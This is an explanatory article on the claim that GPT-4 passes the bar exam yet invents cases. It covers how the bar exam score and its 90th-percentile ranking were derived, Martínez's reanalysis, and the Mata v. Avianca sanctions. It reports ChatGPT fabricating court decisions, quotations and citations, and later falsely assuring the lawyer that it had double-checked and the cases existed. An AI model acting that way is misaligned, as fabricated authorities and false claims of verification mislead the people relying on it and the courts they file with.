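# The claim that GPT-4 passes the bar exam but invents cases

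## The two facts and the argument built on them

GPT-4 is a language model that the American AI company OpenAI released on March 14, 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's score on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), the two-day licensing exam for lawyers in most US states, as 298 out of 400 and estimates that this was at about the 90th percentile of test takers. On June 22, 2023, P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* over a brief that cited nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

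Writers began to cite these two facts together as soon as the lawyers' mistake became news, and some still do. They usually conclude that exam scores overstate how well AI can do legal work. They reason that a program outscored nine in ten aspiring lawyers, yet did something that hardly any of them would do. Whether their conclusion follows depends on how OpenAI arrived at the score, what candidates have to do in the exam, and whether GPT-4 had anything to do with the invented cases.

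A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. It is trained on an enormous quantity of writing and answers from the patterns in that writing alone unless someone also gives it documents from a database or the web, which engineers call retrieval. *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself* (Weiser and Schweber, 2023), a New York Times report on the Mata hearing, describes prediction in much the same way. Prediction does not include checking whether a statement is true. The best known of the invented cases in Mata, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", has the parties, volume, page, court and year that a lawyer expects in a citation, but no such decision exists.

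Researchers use "hallucination" to mean false content that a language model states as fact. One kind is a fabricated citation, which refers to a court decision that does not exist. A model can also cite a real decision but misquote it or misdescribe what the court held, and looking up the case name will not catch that error.

In the report that included the bar exam result, OpenAI warned that GPT-4 still "hallucinates" facts and makes reasoning errors, and urged great care with the model's output. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) also cautioned in their academic study of the result, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, that the model may "hallucinate sources", and they wanted a human to stay involved in any legal use.

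### The order of events

Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart struck his knee on a flight in 2019. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had filed it too late, and his lawyers answered with the brief in question. The exchange of filings, which The New Republic followed, coincided almost to the day with the launch of GPT-4. The argument over the percentile also started that spring, when Eric Martínez, a researcher who studies legal language, posted *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*.

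| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT, a chat interface to a GPT-3.5 model |
| March 1, 2023 | Mata's lawyers file the ten-page brief with the fabricated citations |
| March 14 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 and announces the bar exam result |
| March 15 | Avianca's lawyers tell the court that they cannot find most of the cases |
| April 11 | The court orders Mata's lawyers to produce copies of the decisions |
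| May | The lawyers tell the court that the cases came from ChatGPT; Martínez posts his paper |
| June 8 | Castel questions the lawyers at a hearing |
| June 22 | Castel sanctions them and imposes a $5,000 fine |

On March 15, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they had been "unable to locate most of the case law cited". The same day, Illinois Tech, where the law professor Daniel Martin Katz teaches, issued a press release about his study. The release, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), presented the result as proof that an AI program could perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". That claim goes well beyond a passing score, and it is roughly the one people were answering when they brought up Mata.

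### How writers put the comparison

An early example is *ChatGPT v. the Legal System*, published on May 29, 2023 by Hackaday, a site for hardware and software enthusiasts. It recalled that GPT-4 "seemingly aced the Uniform Bar Exam", which had led many people to suggest that the legal profession was at risk, and then argued from the Mata affair that language models were so far "mostly a hindrance to attorneys". A day later, Newman's *ChatGPT's Legal Trouble*, a post for teachers of business communication, made the contrast in one sentence: "ChatGPT might pass the bar exam, but it created havoc in a lawsuit."

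The fullest version of the argument appeared shortly before the June 8 hearing, in the newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, a company that teaches AI courses online. *Lawyers, Beware LLMs* began by excusing the lawyer, saying that people outside the field might reasonably assume the technology was fit for legal research, given GPT-4's reported place in the 90th percentile. It added in brackets that a recent reappraisal had lowered the figure to somewhere between the 68th and the 48th. It concluded that a model's results on such tests do not always "map well to human performance", since even a beginner at law school knows not to make cases up. It also asked researchers who test models on professional qualifications to resist hype.

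The New York Times printed the two facts together without connecting them in an argument. It ran Weiser and Schweber's account of the hearing with a sidebar on the new chatbots, which told readers that GPT-4 could "ace the Uniform Bar Exam". Lawyers also paired the two facts. Proskauer's *Artificially Unintelligent* (2023), a law firm's note of June 30 on the sanctions, opens by granting that ChatGPT "may be smart enough to pass the bar exam" and then immediately advises caution.

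*Caveat Lector* (Mik, 2024), a long article by a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, is mostly about why language models hallucinate. Mik then addresses an objection she expects, that GPT-4 can't be that bad if it passed the bar exam. She answers that a single pass offers "limited insights" into how the model would handle real legal problems.

Writers have continued to pair the two facts since the case that prompted the comparison. *Lawyer fined 10000 for using ChatGPT to generate quotations* (October 2025), an article in Fresno State's student newspaper, The Collegian, presents the bar exam claim and the doubts about it alongside a newer case involving another lawyer's brief.

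### Three claims in one comparison

The comparison can carry three separate claims, and the DeepLearning.AI paragraph carries all of them at once.

The claim can mean that OpenAI exaggerated the score. This is the point of the newsletter's aside about Martínez's reappraisal, which describes the "score" as going down, although the figures it gives are percentiles. Martínez (2024) put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile of candidates at a recent July exam, and lower still on the essays. If he is right, GPT-4 was a fairly ordinary candidate rather than an outstanding one, but its score of 298 was still a pass, because the pass marks at the time ran from 260 in states such as Alabama to 273 in Arizona. Ordinary candidates do not make up cases either, so an inflated percentile, even if Martínez has proved it, cannot explain what happened in Mata.

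Another possibility is that the score was real but the exam is a poor measure of legal competence. Mik argues this when she observes that GPT-4 answered multiple-choice questions about contract law and did not have to draft or interpret a contract. She quotes the legal writer Ben Bratman, who wrote of human candidates in 2015 that the exam manages to "underemphasize real-world skills". DeepLearning.AI made the narrower point that a score that is good evidence about a person may be weak evidence about a program. The typical candidate has spent at least seven years in higher education, as Katz and colleagues note, so examiners hardly need to check whether candidates know that a cited case has to exist. On this reading, there may be nothing wrong with using the exam to test people.

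The remaining claim is that the system that passed the exam also invented the cases. Nobody quoted above argues for this. Newman's "it" and Proskauer's "ChatGPT" each refer to both the system that took the exam and the one that invented cases in the lawsuit, so a reader assumes they are the same. But ChatGPT is a chat service that OpenAI has run on different models, the first of which was GPT-3.5. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 scored 213 on the bar exam, around the 10th percentile and well below the passing score in any state that uses the UBE.

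If GPT-3.5 invented the Mata cases, the comparison pairs GPT-4's exam result with an error by a different model, one that failed the exam. It would then no longer be an example of a high score misleading people about the model that earned it. The timing is already a problem for the comparison, since Mata's lawyers filed their brief thirteen days before GPT-4 came out.

Each claim therefore needs to be tested separately. The marking of the exam and the choice of comparison group come first, because they bear on the charge of exaggeration. The court record comes next, because it bears on which model the lawyers used. Whether the exam is a poor measure depends on the tasks in it and on how models have since performed when researchers asked them for legal citations.

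### What candidates do in the Uniform Bar Exam

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a nonprofit in Wisconsin, produces the UBE. According to NCBE's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*, 41 jurisdictions used it in 2023, including the District of Columbia and the Virgin Islands. The exam has three parts and takes twelve hours over two days, in February or July.

| Part | Questions | Time | Share of score | What candidates receive |
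|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 50% | Facts and four possible answers |
| Multistate Essay Examination (MEE) | 6 essays | 3 hours | 30% | Facts and questions |
| Multistate Performance Test (MPT) | 2 practical writing tasks | 3 hours | 20% | Facts, instructions and all the legal sources |

The MBE takes the second day and allows a little under two minutes a question. Each question describes a situation, and the candidate picks the answer the law supports. NCBE (2023) lists seven subjects: civil procedure, constitutional law, contracts, criminal law and procedure, evidence, real property and torts. Candidates must know the rules from memory, but they never have to say where a rule comes from.

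Memory matters as much in the MEE. Candidates have half an hour per essay to read an invented set of facts, identify the legal issues and write a reasoned analysis. NCBE's *The Multistate Essay Examination (MEE)* lists subjects beyond those of the MBE, including family law, trusts and secured transactions. A candidate might well name a rule or a famous case, but the aim is to show an understanding of the principles that decide the problem. NCBE's description does not mention finding authorities.

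The MPT is the part of the exam that looks most like a lawyer's job, and the most relevant part for the comparison with Mata. Each task lasts 90 minutes and comes with a File and a Library. The File opens with a memorandum setting the assignment, followed by documents about the client's situation, some of them irrelevant. The Library, according to NCBE's *Instructions for Taking the MPT* (2023), "contains the legal authorities needed to complete the task", along with some irrelevant ones. The candidate has to work out which cases and statutes matter and apply them. NCBE's *Preparing for the MPT* says explicitly that the MPT is "not a test of substantive law".

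NCBE sets the problems in a fictitious state called Franklin, and its writers may use real cases in the Library, alter them or make them up. Candidates are to assume that the courts decided these cases where and when the booklet indicates, and to read even familiar-looking ones as if they were new. When citing a case, they may abbreviate its name and omit page references. Mata's lawyers, by contrast, had to find their own authorities, and opposing counsel would look each one up.

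GPT-4 took the three-part bar exam, which some jurisdictions began replacing with the NextGen UBE in July 2026. The Bar Examiner (2026), NCBE's magazine, gives February 2028 as the last date for the older exam.

### Scaled scores and percentiles

The 298 is a scaled score. Some sittings of the exam are harder than others, so NCBE compares the difficulty of each new MBE with that of earlier ones and adjusts the marks to a common scale. This procedure, called equating, is meant to make a given scaled score represent the same level of performance in any year. The states grade the essays and performance tasks, and NCBE converts those marks to the MBE's scale and calculates the total out of 400. There is generally no minimum for any single part, so a candidate who does very well on the multiple-choice questions can pass with weaker essays.

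A percentile gives the share of a stated group that scored lower, so it can change with the group even if the score stays the same. In 2023, NCBE reported an average total of 260.9 in February and 281.8 in July. Adding up its published distributions puts a score of 300 above about 91% of the people who sat the exam in February, but only about 69% of those who sat it in July. The groups differ because people who failed in July and are trying again make up much of the February group. Martínez's dispute with OpenAI's 90th percentile figure is largely about which of these groups GPT-4 should be compared with.

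## GPT-4's bar exam score and Martínez's reanalysis of the percentile

OpenAI relied on four outside collaborators for the bar exam test: the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, and Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo of Casetext, a legal software company. They tested an early version of GPT-4 before its release. Casetext had a commercial interest in the result because its legal assistant, CoCounsel, ran on GPT-4, as LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023) reported. Arredondo was also one of the company's founders. However, the four posted the model's essay answers and the grades they gave them online, where anyone can check them.

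### How the researchers reached 297

For the multiple-choice half of the exam, the MBE, the researchers used a 200-question practice exam that NCBE had assembled from past official questions. They told GPT-4 to respond as if it were taking the bar exam and to rank its three best answers. In one version of the prompt, they also asked for a justification and a legal citation. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 18 runs.

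GPT-4 averaged 75.7% correct on the multiple-choice questions. Students on NCBE's practice platform average 68%, an early version of ChatGPT scored 49.2%, and guessing would give 25%. GPT-4 scored 88.1% in contracts but 61.1% in civil procedure and 64.9% in torts. In about 15% of the torts questions, it ranked the correct answer last of the four. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for the test questions and found none, so the model was probably not repeating answers it had seen.

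The essays (MEE) and performance tasks (MPT) came from the July 2022 exam. In early trials, both models wrote more detailed answers when given one part of a question at a time, so the researchers entered each part separately with the full set of facts, lightly reworded as complete sentences where the part itself needed it. They did the same with the performance tasks, cutting the assignment memorandum down to a single part for each run and placing it after the documents. Human candidates get all the parts at once. The performance tasks were also too long for the public version of ChatGPT, so OpenAI supplied a version that could take in about twice as much text.

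Two of the authors, a tenured law professor and an attorney licensed in several jurisdictions, graded the answers together on the six-point scale that most states use. They compared them with "representative good answers", which state bars publish from real candidates' papers. Katz and colleagues say they tried to mark conservatively, and that peers who looked at selected samples gave the same grades or higher. GPT-4's essay scores ranged from 3.5 for civil procedure to 5.0 for evidence.

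| Part | GPT-4's result | GPT-4's points | ChatGPT's result | ChatGPT's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBE | 75.7% correct | 157 of 200 | 49.2% correct | 116 of 200 |
| MEE | 4.2 out of 6 | 84 of 120 | 3.0 out of 6 | 60 of 120 |
| MPT | 4.2 out of 6 | 56 of 80 | 2.8 out of 6 | 37 of 80 |
| Total | | 297 of 400 | | 213 of 400 |

OpenAI's figure of 298 is a point higher because it counts 158 for the MBE. The difference has no bearing on anything that follows.

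GPT-4's essay grade of 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, and its 84 and 56 points are exactly 70% of the points available. ChatGPT's essay points fit the same rule, so the researchers seem to have converted grades to points in simple proportion. In a real sitting, examiners put the essay marks on the MBE's scale, and the value of a 4.2 depends on the marks other candidates received. The proportional conversion is sensible near the pass mark, since a grade of 4, which most states regard as a pass, comes to 133 out of 200, or half of the 266 that a candidate needs in New York. Above the pass mark the conversion is a guess, because the extra two tenths of a grade could be worth more or less than the seven points GPT-4 received for them, depending on how closely human grades cluster.

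### Where the 90th percentile came from

In an appendix to its technical report, OpenAI identifies the score distributions behind GPT-4's percentiles for the SAT, the GRE and other exams, but not for the bar exam. No official distribution was available at the time. The tutoring company JD Advising explains in *UBE Percentiles* that NCBE does not release UBE percentiles. The usual substitute is a chart that the Illinois bar authorities published for their own exam.

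Katz and his co-authors wrote in a footnote to their March 2023 draft that, on "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration", ChatGPT would land below the 10th percentile and GPT-4 would be "approaching the 90th". Martínez quotes the footnote in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*. The chart was for Illinois's February 2019 exam, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023).

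OpenAI's figures appear to be rounded from this footnote. "Below the 10th" matches the "~10th" that OpenAI printed for GPT-3.5, and "approaching the 90th" matches the "~90th" for GPT-4, which became "the top 10% of test takers" in the report's text. The chart puts GPT-4 slightly lower. A score of 290 is at the 85th percentile and 300 is at the 90th, so GPT-4's 298 falls at about the 89th, just outside the top tenth. ChatGPT's 213 falls at about the 2nd.

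Not all press coverage that spring rounded the figure up. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* used the footnote's more careful phrase and attributed it to Katz and Bommarito.

Illinois did not adopt the UBE until July 2019, so the February chart describes a similar but not identical exam. A much bigger problem is that repeat takers make up most of the February sitting. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 of them and 284 first-timers. This raises the percentile of a given score. In *February 2019 MBE Percentiles*, the tutor Silverman (2019) reports that an MBE score of 140 was at the 49th percentile in Illinois in July 2018 and at the 73rd the following February.

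### Martínez's percentiles

Martínez kept GPT-4's score of 298 but changed the group of test-takers it was compared with. He made three comparisons, each covering the whole exam and its two halves separately.

| Comparison group | Total | MBE | Essays and performance tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who sat in July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

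The July figures come from the Illinois chart for July 2018. They are the easiest to defend because GPT-4's essay questions came from a July exam and the calculation needs no statistical model. A score of 300 is at the 70th percentile on that chart, compared with the 90th on the February chart. OpenAI's percentile was roughly right for a February sitting but about 20 percentile points too high for a July one.

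Martínez wanted to compare GPT-4 with first-timers alone, because about 23% of July candidates nationally are also repeating the exam, and they score about 16 points lower on the MBE than first-timers. No chart covers only first-timers, so he estimated one by assuming that their scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. He could then calculate the curve from just the average score and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread.

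NCBE reports that first-timers average 143.8 on the MBE. Since scaling gives the essays about the same average, Martínez doubled the figure to get 287.6 for the whole exam. He worked out the standard deviation from New York, the state with the most candidates. He used the share of first-timers who fell below New York's pass mark to find how many standard deviations that mark lies below the average, then divided the gap in points by that number. His table of percentiles implies a standard deviation of about 35 points.

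GPT-4's place among first-timers follows from there:

(298 − 287.6) ÷ 35 ≈ 0.3

GPT-4's score was 0.3 standard deviations above the first-timers' average, which on a normal curve is higher than about 62% of their scores. To compare GPT-4 with only those who passed, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. This removes about 31 of every 100 first-timers and leaves 69. GPT-4 outscored 62 of the original 100, including the 31 who failed, so it beat 31 of the 69 who passed, or about 45%.

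The weakness of this calculation is that it combines a national average with the pass rate in New York, whose candidates may not be typical. The effect on the result is modest. With a standard deviation of 30 instead of 35, GPT-4 is at the 64th percentile of first-time test takers, and with 40 it is at the 60th. Among those who passed, its percentile ranges from the 49th to the 41st.

Martínez's abstract gives the last figure as the 48th percentile, but his results section gives it as the 45th. His method yields the 48th percentile for a score of 300, so he probably rounded the score up, possibly in an earlier draft. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of training language models to answer MBE questions, cites the 45th, while most of the press coverage used the abstract's figure.

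Martínez calls the people who passed "qualified attorneys", which could mislead readers, because they are candidates who have just passed an exam. Nobody measured GPT-4 against practicing lawyers. Excluding everyone who failed also lowers the percentile of the remaining scores. A score of exactly 270, for example, drops from the 31st percentile to the bottom.

The same effect accounts for much of GPT-4's 15th percentile on the essays. Martínez removed everyone with an essay score under 135, only five points below GPT-4's 140. This assumes that they all failed, but some candidates pass with essay scores below 135 because they make up the points on the MBE. Including them would raise GPT-4's percentile somewhat. Martínez admits in a note that the assumption is implausible, but expects the errors in the two halves of the exam to cancel out on average.

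No single comparison group is correct. According to *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024), written for the state bar association, Martínez told a class for New York lawyers that the fairest comparison is with first-time takers or, if the percentile is meant to give information about actual lawyers, with those who passed. But OpenAI wrote "test takers", which includes repeat candidates. The claim as worded therefore calls for the July figure, or for a blend of July and February that would fall between the 68th and 89th percentiles, short of the 90th.

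### Martínez's check of the score

Martínez also checked whether GPT-4's score of 298 was accurate. He bought the same MBE questions and repeated the test with more temperature settings and more runs, 50 in all. GPT-4 answered 75.6% correctly, almost exactly what Katz's group had found, and temperature made no significant difference.

The prompt affected GPT-4's accuracy. When Martínez wrote only "Please answer the following question", accuracy fell to 70.9%. When he added sample questions with worked answers to the best of the earlier prompts, it rose to 79.5%. He converts these results to about 150 and 164 points. If the essay points stay the same, GPT-4's total would be 290 with the plain prompt and 304 with the elaborate one, or roughly the 53rd and 68th percentiles of first-timers. Changing the prompt can therefore move GPT-4's rank more than comparing it with all July candidates instead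 of first-timers. Katz and his colleagues reported a result between these two, which counts in their favor because they could have reported a better one.

Martínez was more worried about the essays. State graders are trained to apply guidelines and a detailed point sheet for each question. Before they start, they all grade the same 30 essays without knowing who wrote them, and compare results until they agree on what each mark means. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not replicate this. They report no rubric and no training in bar exam grading, and they knew from the outset that they were marking a language model's answers. The good answers they used for comparison are also a loose standard. Maryland's examiners describe theirs as neither average passing answers nor necessarily perfect ones, and do not say what marks they received. The peers who checked the grades saw blinded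 samples, but Katz and colleagues report no rubric for them either.

Martínez is also suspicious because GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the GRE's writing section or on two school exams in English, and scored far below the 90th percentile on all of them. This is weaker evidence than his points about procedure, because graders of those exams judge the quality of the writing, while bar graders mainly reward finding the right rule and applying it to the facts. A model might improve at one of these skills without improving at the other.

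Martínez did not regrade the answers. His objections make the essay score uncertain but don't show that it is too high. There is some reason to suspect that it is, because the researchers entered the questions part by part to get better answers. Graders who know that an answer came from GPT-4 may also mark it too generously or too harshly.

To show how much the grading could matter, Martínez supposes that GPT-4 deserved nine fewer points on the essays. He writes that its "estimated relative performance" would then drop to the 31st percentile of July candidates, the 24th of first-timers and below the 5th of those who passed. These percentiles are for the essays alone, though he does not make this clear. GPT-4's total score would be 289, still at about the 58th percentile in July. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* repeated the example as though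 losing nine points would lower GPT-4's overall standing that far. It also reported the 48th and 15th percentiles as GPT-4's standing among first-timers, but Martínez had calculated them for people who passed.

### The reply

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile figure. They agreed with Martínez that the lack of official score distributions made it difficult to convert scores to percentiles, but called their figure conservative.

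One defense of "GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" was that it left out GPT-4's high essay scores. The published grades don't appear to show this, since the 4.2 the paper used is exactly the average of all six essays, including the 5.0 for evidence. The excluded scores may have been more generous marks that some of the researchers' peers gave. Either way, stricter essay grading would make the 297 more trustworthy but would not justify ranking it against February test-takers.

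Their other reason was that the Illinois chart predates the Covid-19 pandemic. They cited anecdotal evidence that law students had learned less since then, in which case the same score would beat more people today. Anecdotes can't show how large the decline was, and it would have had to be large to put GPT-4's score at the 90th percentile. On the Illinois chart for July 2018, the 90th percentile is a score of 320, 22 points above GPT-4's. Neither reason addresses Martínez's main objection, that repeat takers make up most of the February group.

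They also promised that the final version of their paper would "correct points of confusion and misunderstanding". It came out in April 2024, and its main text compares GPT-4's score with the states' pass marks but gives no percentile for the total score. Katz and colleagues list Martínez's paper among their references but don't discuss his argument in the main text. When Live Science asked OpenAI about his findings in 2024, a spokesperson pointed to the appendix of the technical report, where the only relevant information is that Casetext and Stanford's CodeX center ran the exam.

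Martínez has the better argument about the percentile, and the figure for July candidates is the one to quote. He accepts that GPT-4 passed, and writes that the essay grades would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to change that. With 157 points from the MBE, GPT-4 needed 116 more to pass in Arizona, the strictest state, and 103 more in Alabama, one of the most lenient. Converted back in the same proportion, those points equal average essay grades of about 3.5 and 3.1 out of 6. The two graders gave GPT-4 a 4.2 and ChatGPT about 2.9.

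## How the invented cases in Mata v. Avianca arose, and from which model

Roberto Mata's lawyers had to overcome a filing deadline. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue an airline. Mata was injured in August 2019, and the suit that reached Castel's court began in February 2022, about five months too late. But Avianca was in bankruptcy for much of that time, and a bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company. If it also paused the two-year period, which lawyers call tolling, Mata had sued in time.

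Steven Schwartz did the research. He had practiced in New York's state courts for about 30 years, mainly on workers' compensation and personal injury cases, and knew little about the treaty or federal bankruptcy law. He was not licensed to appear in the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed what Schwartz wrote. LoDuca checked the brief for style but read none of the cases it cited, according to Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the fullest account of the affair.

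Schwartz's firm used a research service called Fastcase and did not pay for Westlaw or LexisNexis, which cost much more. A billing error had cut off full searches of federal cases on Fastcase, according to the *Memorandum of Law* (2023) by Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, who represented Schwartz and the firm. Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from his children and the press. He assumed it was "like a super search engine" and used it in February 2023.

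### What Schwartz asked for

Schwartz began by telling ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the convention. In a reply that cited no cases, ChatGPT described the treaty and the bankruptcy rules in general terms, cautioned that the answer depended on the country where the passenger sued, and then stated the conclusion he had asked for.

He next told it to "provide case law in support". ChatGPT answered that several American courts had ruled this way and listed three examples, with citations, summaries and long, favorable quotations. He followed with "show me specific holdings in federal cases" where an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, then "show me more cases", then "give me some cases" in which the convention allowed such a pause. When he asked to see a particular decision, ChatGPT replied "Certainly!" and provided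 what purported to be a brief excerpt.

In the first prompt that Castel quotes, Schwartz asks for one side of the argument, and in the rest he assumes that supporting decisions exist. He doesn't ask in any of them whether the argument is correct. According to the live notes that make up most of Lee's *Lawyer Suing Avianca Used ChatGPT Which Invented 6 Cases*, Castel asked Schwartz at the June 8 hearing whether he had wanted an objective view or only cases for his side, and Schwartz answered that he had asked for ChatGPT's analysis. The prompts support Castel's suspicion that Schwartz wanted only cases for his side.

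*Fake Cases Real Consequences* (Lyon, 2023) explains that ChatGPT had no connection to legal databases but could reproduce the form of a citation. A database search for decisions that don't exist returns nothing or a list of irrelevant ones, whereas ChatGPT answered by continuing the text of the conversation. In ordinary writing, a request for cases is usually followed by cases, so a list of cases was the likely continuation whether or not the model had real ones to include. The text it continued also included its own earlier replies. Once ChatGPT had stated that several courts accepted the argument, an answer admitting that there were no more cases, or none at all, would have clashed with those replies.

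Schwartz's assumption was probably wrong as well. Avianca's lawyers told the court that Mata had cited no "existing authority" for pausing the filing deadline, and Castel dismissed the suit as filed too late. A model asked to support a well-settled rule can often repeat a famous case from its training data, but it has much less to repeat when a proposition has little or no support in real decisions.

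Some cases in the brief were real. The court ordered copies of nine decisions, and Schwartz could print two of them from Fastcase. But Avianca's lawyers wrote that the few cases they could find did not support the points the brief cited them for. Castel agreed, except about two decisions on the general standard for dismissing a lawsuit.

### The Varghese decision

The lawyers' brief, LoDuca's *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023), relies most heavily on "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". It quotes a long passage in which the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit supposedly adopts the exact position Mata needed. That passage cites "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines". The brief also quotes Zicherman at length, in a passage that cites "Miller v. United Airlines", and none of the three cases exists as cited.

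Castel traced details of Varghese to real cases and judges. Its citation, 925 F.3d 1339, leads to *J.D. v. Azar*, a different appeals court's decision, which begins on page 1291 of the same volume. Its docket number belongs to a case against the US Attorney General. Two of its three judges sit on the Eleventh Circuit, but the third, Patrick Higginbotham, sits on the Fifth. The Higginbotham error is weaker evidence of fabrication, because appeals courts sometimes borrow judges, and Maulsby and colleagues point out that an asterisk beside his name could have suggested he was visiting.

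The decision's story is harder to excuse. It starts as Susan Varghese's suit over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes the case of Anish Varghese, whom the airline kept off an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. He files for one kind of bankruptcy but is later described as being in another, and the text stops without a conclusion. Castel read some of this aloud at the hearing and asked, "Can we agree that's legal gibberish?" Schwartz replied that he had thought the confusion came from excerpts of different parts of the case, as Neumeister (2023) reported in *Lawyers tell angry New York judge that A.I. tricked them*.

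Castel found that the invented Varghese decision cites six decisions that do not exist as cited, two of which have the names of real decisions about other matters. Several others, including a ruling on sanctions for lawyers' misconduct, are real and correctly cited, but either do not contain the words quoted or have nothing to do with the point.

The other fake opinions have similar faults. "Petersen v. Iran Air" confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as precedent. Miller applies a treaty on international air travel to the crash of a flight from Denver to Colorado Springs.

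Most of these absurdities were not visible in the brief, because Schwartz had only summaries and excerpts of the opinions when he wrote it. The passages he quoted are orderly and read like a court's writing. The absurdities became easy to see in April, when the lawyers filed longer versions of the opinions.

### What the lawyers did when challenged

Avianca's lawyers were suspicious at once. One of them, Bart Banino, told CBS News that they didn't recognize any of the cases and "figured it was some sort of chatbot". In their March 15 reply, they put quotation marks around the names of the seven decisions they could not find. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it, and Schwartz read it but did nothing.

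When the court ordered copies in April, LoDuca obtained a week's extension by writing that he was on vacation, although Schwartz was the one away. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for the text of the six decisions he could not get from Fastcase, and LoDuca swore to an affidavit that attached the results as excerpts from an unnamed "online database". In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, the programmer Willison (2023) went through the filings and noticed that five of the attachments were scans of ChatGPT screenshots, with the site's down arrow still in the corner. The lawyers told the court that they could not locate Zicherman.

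Schwartz first admitted where the cases had come from in an *Affidavit* (2023) that reached the court on May 25. He wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content" and attached screenshots. In them, he asks whether Varghese is a real case, and ChatGPT says yes. When he asks for the source, ChatGPT apologizes for earlier confusion and states that, "upon double-checking", the case does exist and is on Westlaw and LexisNexis. Willison points out that ChatGPT could not double-check anything. Schwartz finally asks whether the other cases are fake and gets a similar assurance.

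The affidavit gave the impression that these assurances had misled Schwartz before he made a filing. On June 6 he said instead that he had asked ChatGPT the questions only after the court's order of May 4, when he already suspected the answer.

### What Castel punished

Castel opened his order by saying that there is "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool for assistance". He objected to the lawyers' failure to check their filings, and even more to their failure to admit the problem promptly. If they had admitted it soon after March 15, or after the April orders, he wrote, the record "would look quite different".

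Because Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, he needed to find that each man had acted in bad faith. Maulsby and colleagues argued that Schwartz had honestly misunderstood a new technology, whose website warned only that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information". This fairly explains how the research went wrong in February, but not Schwartz's conduct in April. He testified that he had looked for Varghese and couldn't find it, yet he didn't mention this when he supplied the excerpts. Castel concluded that Schwartz had deliberately avoided confirming what he had good reason to suspect. He also held against Schwartz the claim that ChatGPT had merely "supplemented" his research, when it was the only source of his arguments.

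In LoDuca's case, Castel found bad faith in the original brief too, because LoDuca had signed it without making any inquiry. Castel also based the finding on LoDuca's lie about the vacation and the affidavit he swore to in April.

The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 between them and send copies of the order to Mata and to every judge named as an author in the fake decisions. Castel did not make them apologize, because he considered a compelled apology insincere. His ruling concerns lawyers' duties to the court and does not assess how well ChatGPT or any other program can do legal work.

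### Which version of ChatGPT it was

Castel's order, Schwartz's affidavit and his lawyers' memorandum all refer only to "ChatGPT". A version label would most likely appear in the printout of the conversation that Schwartz attached to his June 6 declaration. Castel and Schwartz's lawyers both quote from the printout, but neither mentions a label. The dates are better evidence of the model version, but they have to be considered separately for each ChatGPT output.

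| When Schwartz used ChatGPT | What it produced | Could it have been GPT-4? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | The citations and quotations in the brief | No, OpenAI had not released it |
| April 2023 | Longer texts of six fake decisions | Possibly |
| May 2023, by his later account | Assurances that the cases were real | Possibly |

The invented citations in Mata v. Avianca came from the GPT-3.5 generation of models, which failed the bar exam. The brief is dated February 28, before GPT-4 was released, and OpenAI states that it built ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series. A few outsiders, including the bar exam researchers, had early access to GPT-4, but nothing suggests that Schwartz did.

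The model behind the later material is less certain, because by April paying subscribers could choose GPT-4 within ChatGPT. Schwartz was new to the service and his firm was careful about what it spent on research tools, so he was probably using the free version, but that is a guess.

On May 27, Willison asked ChatGPT to expand the Varghese citation into a full account of the case. He found this surprisingly hard to do without setting off obvious warnings, "even with ChatGPT 3.5", and wondered whether the lawyers had produced the longer texts on purpose to cover up their mistake. He then found a simple prompt to which the 3.5 version sometimes responded with a realistic fake summary and sometimes apologized that it could find no such case.

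Willison's result shows that Schwartz could have gotten the April texts without GPT-4, but it doesn't rule out that he used it. Willison warned that ChatGPT might have behaved differently three months earlier, and there is evidence that it did. When Schwartz's lawyers asked ChatGPT his original questions again in early June, the answers included substantial disclaimers that, according to Maulsby and colleagues, had not appeared the first time.

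Even if GPT-4 wrote the April texts, it would have been elaborating on cases that an older model had already invented and that Schwartz requested by name. That would be a serious fault, but a different one from inventing the citations in the brief.

Different models passed the bar exam and invented the Mata citations, so the claim that one system did both is false. Schwartz did his research before OpenAI announced GPT-4's score, so the score could not have led him to use ChatGPT, contrary to what the DeepLearning.AI newsletter implied.

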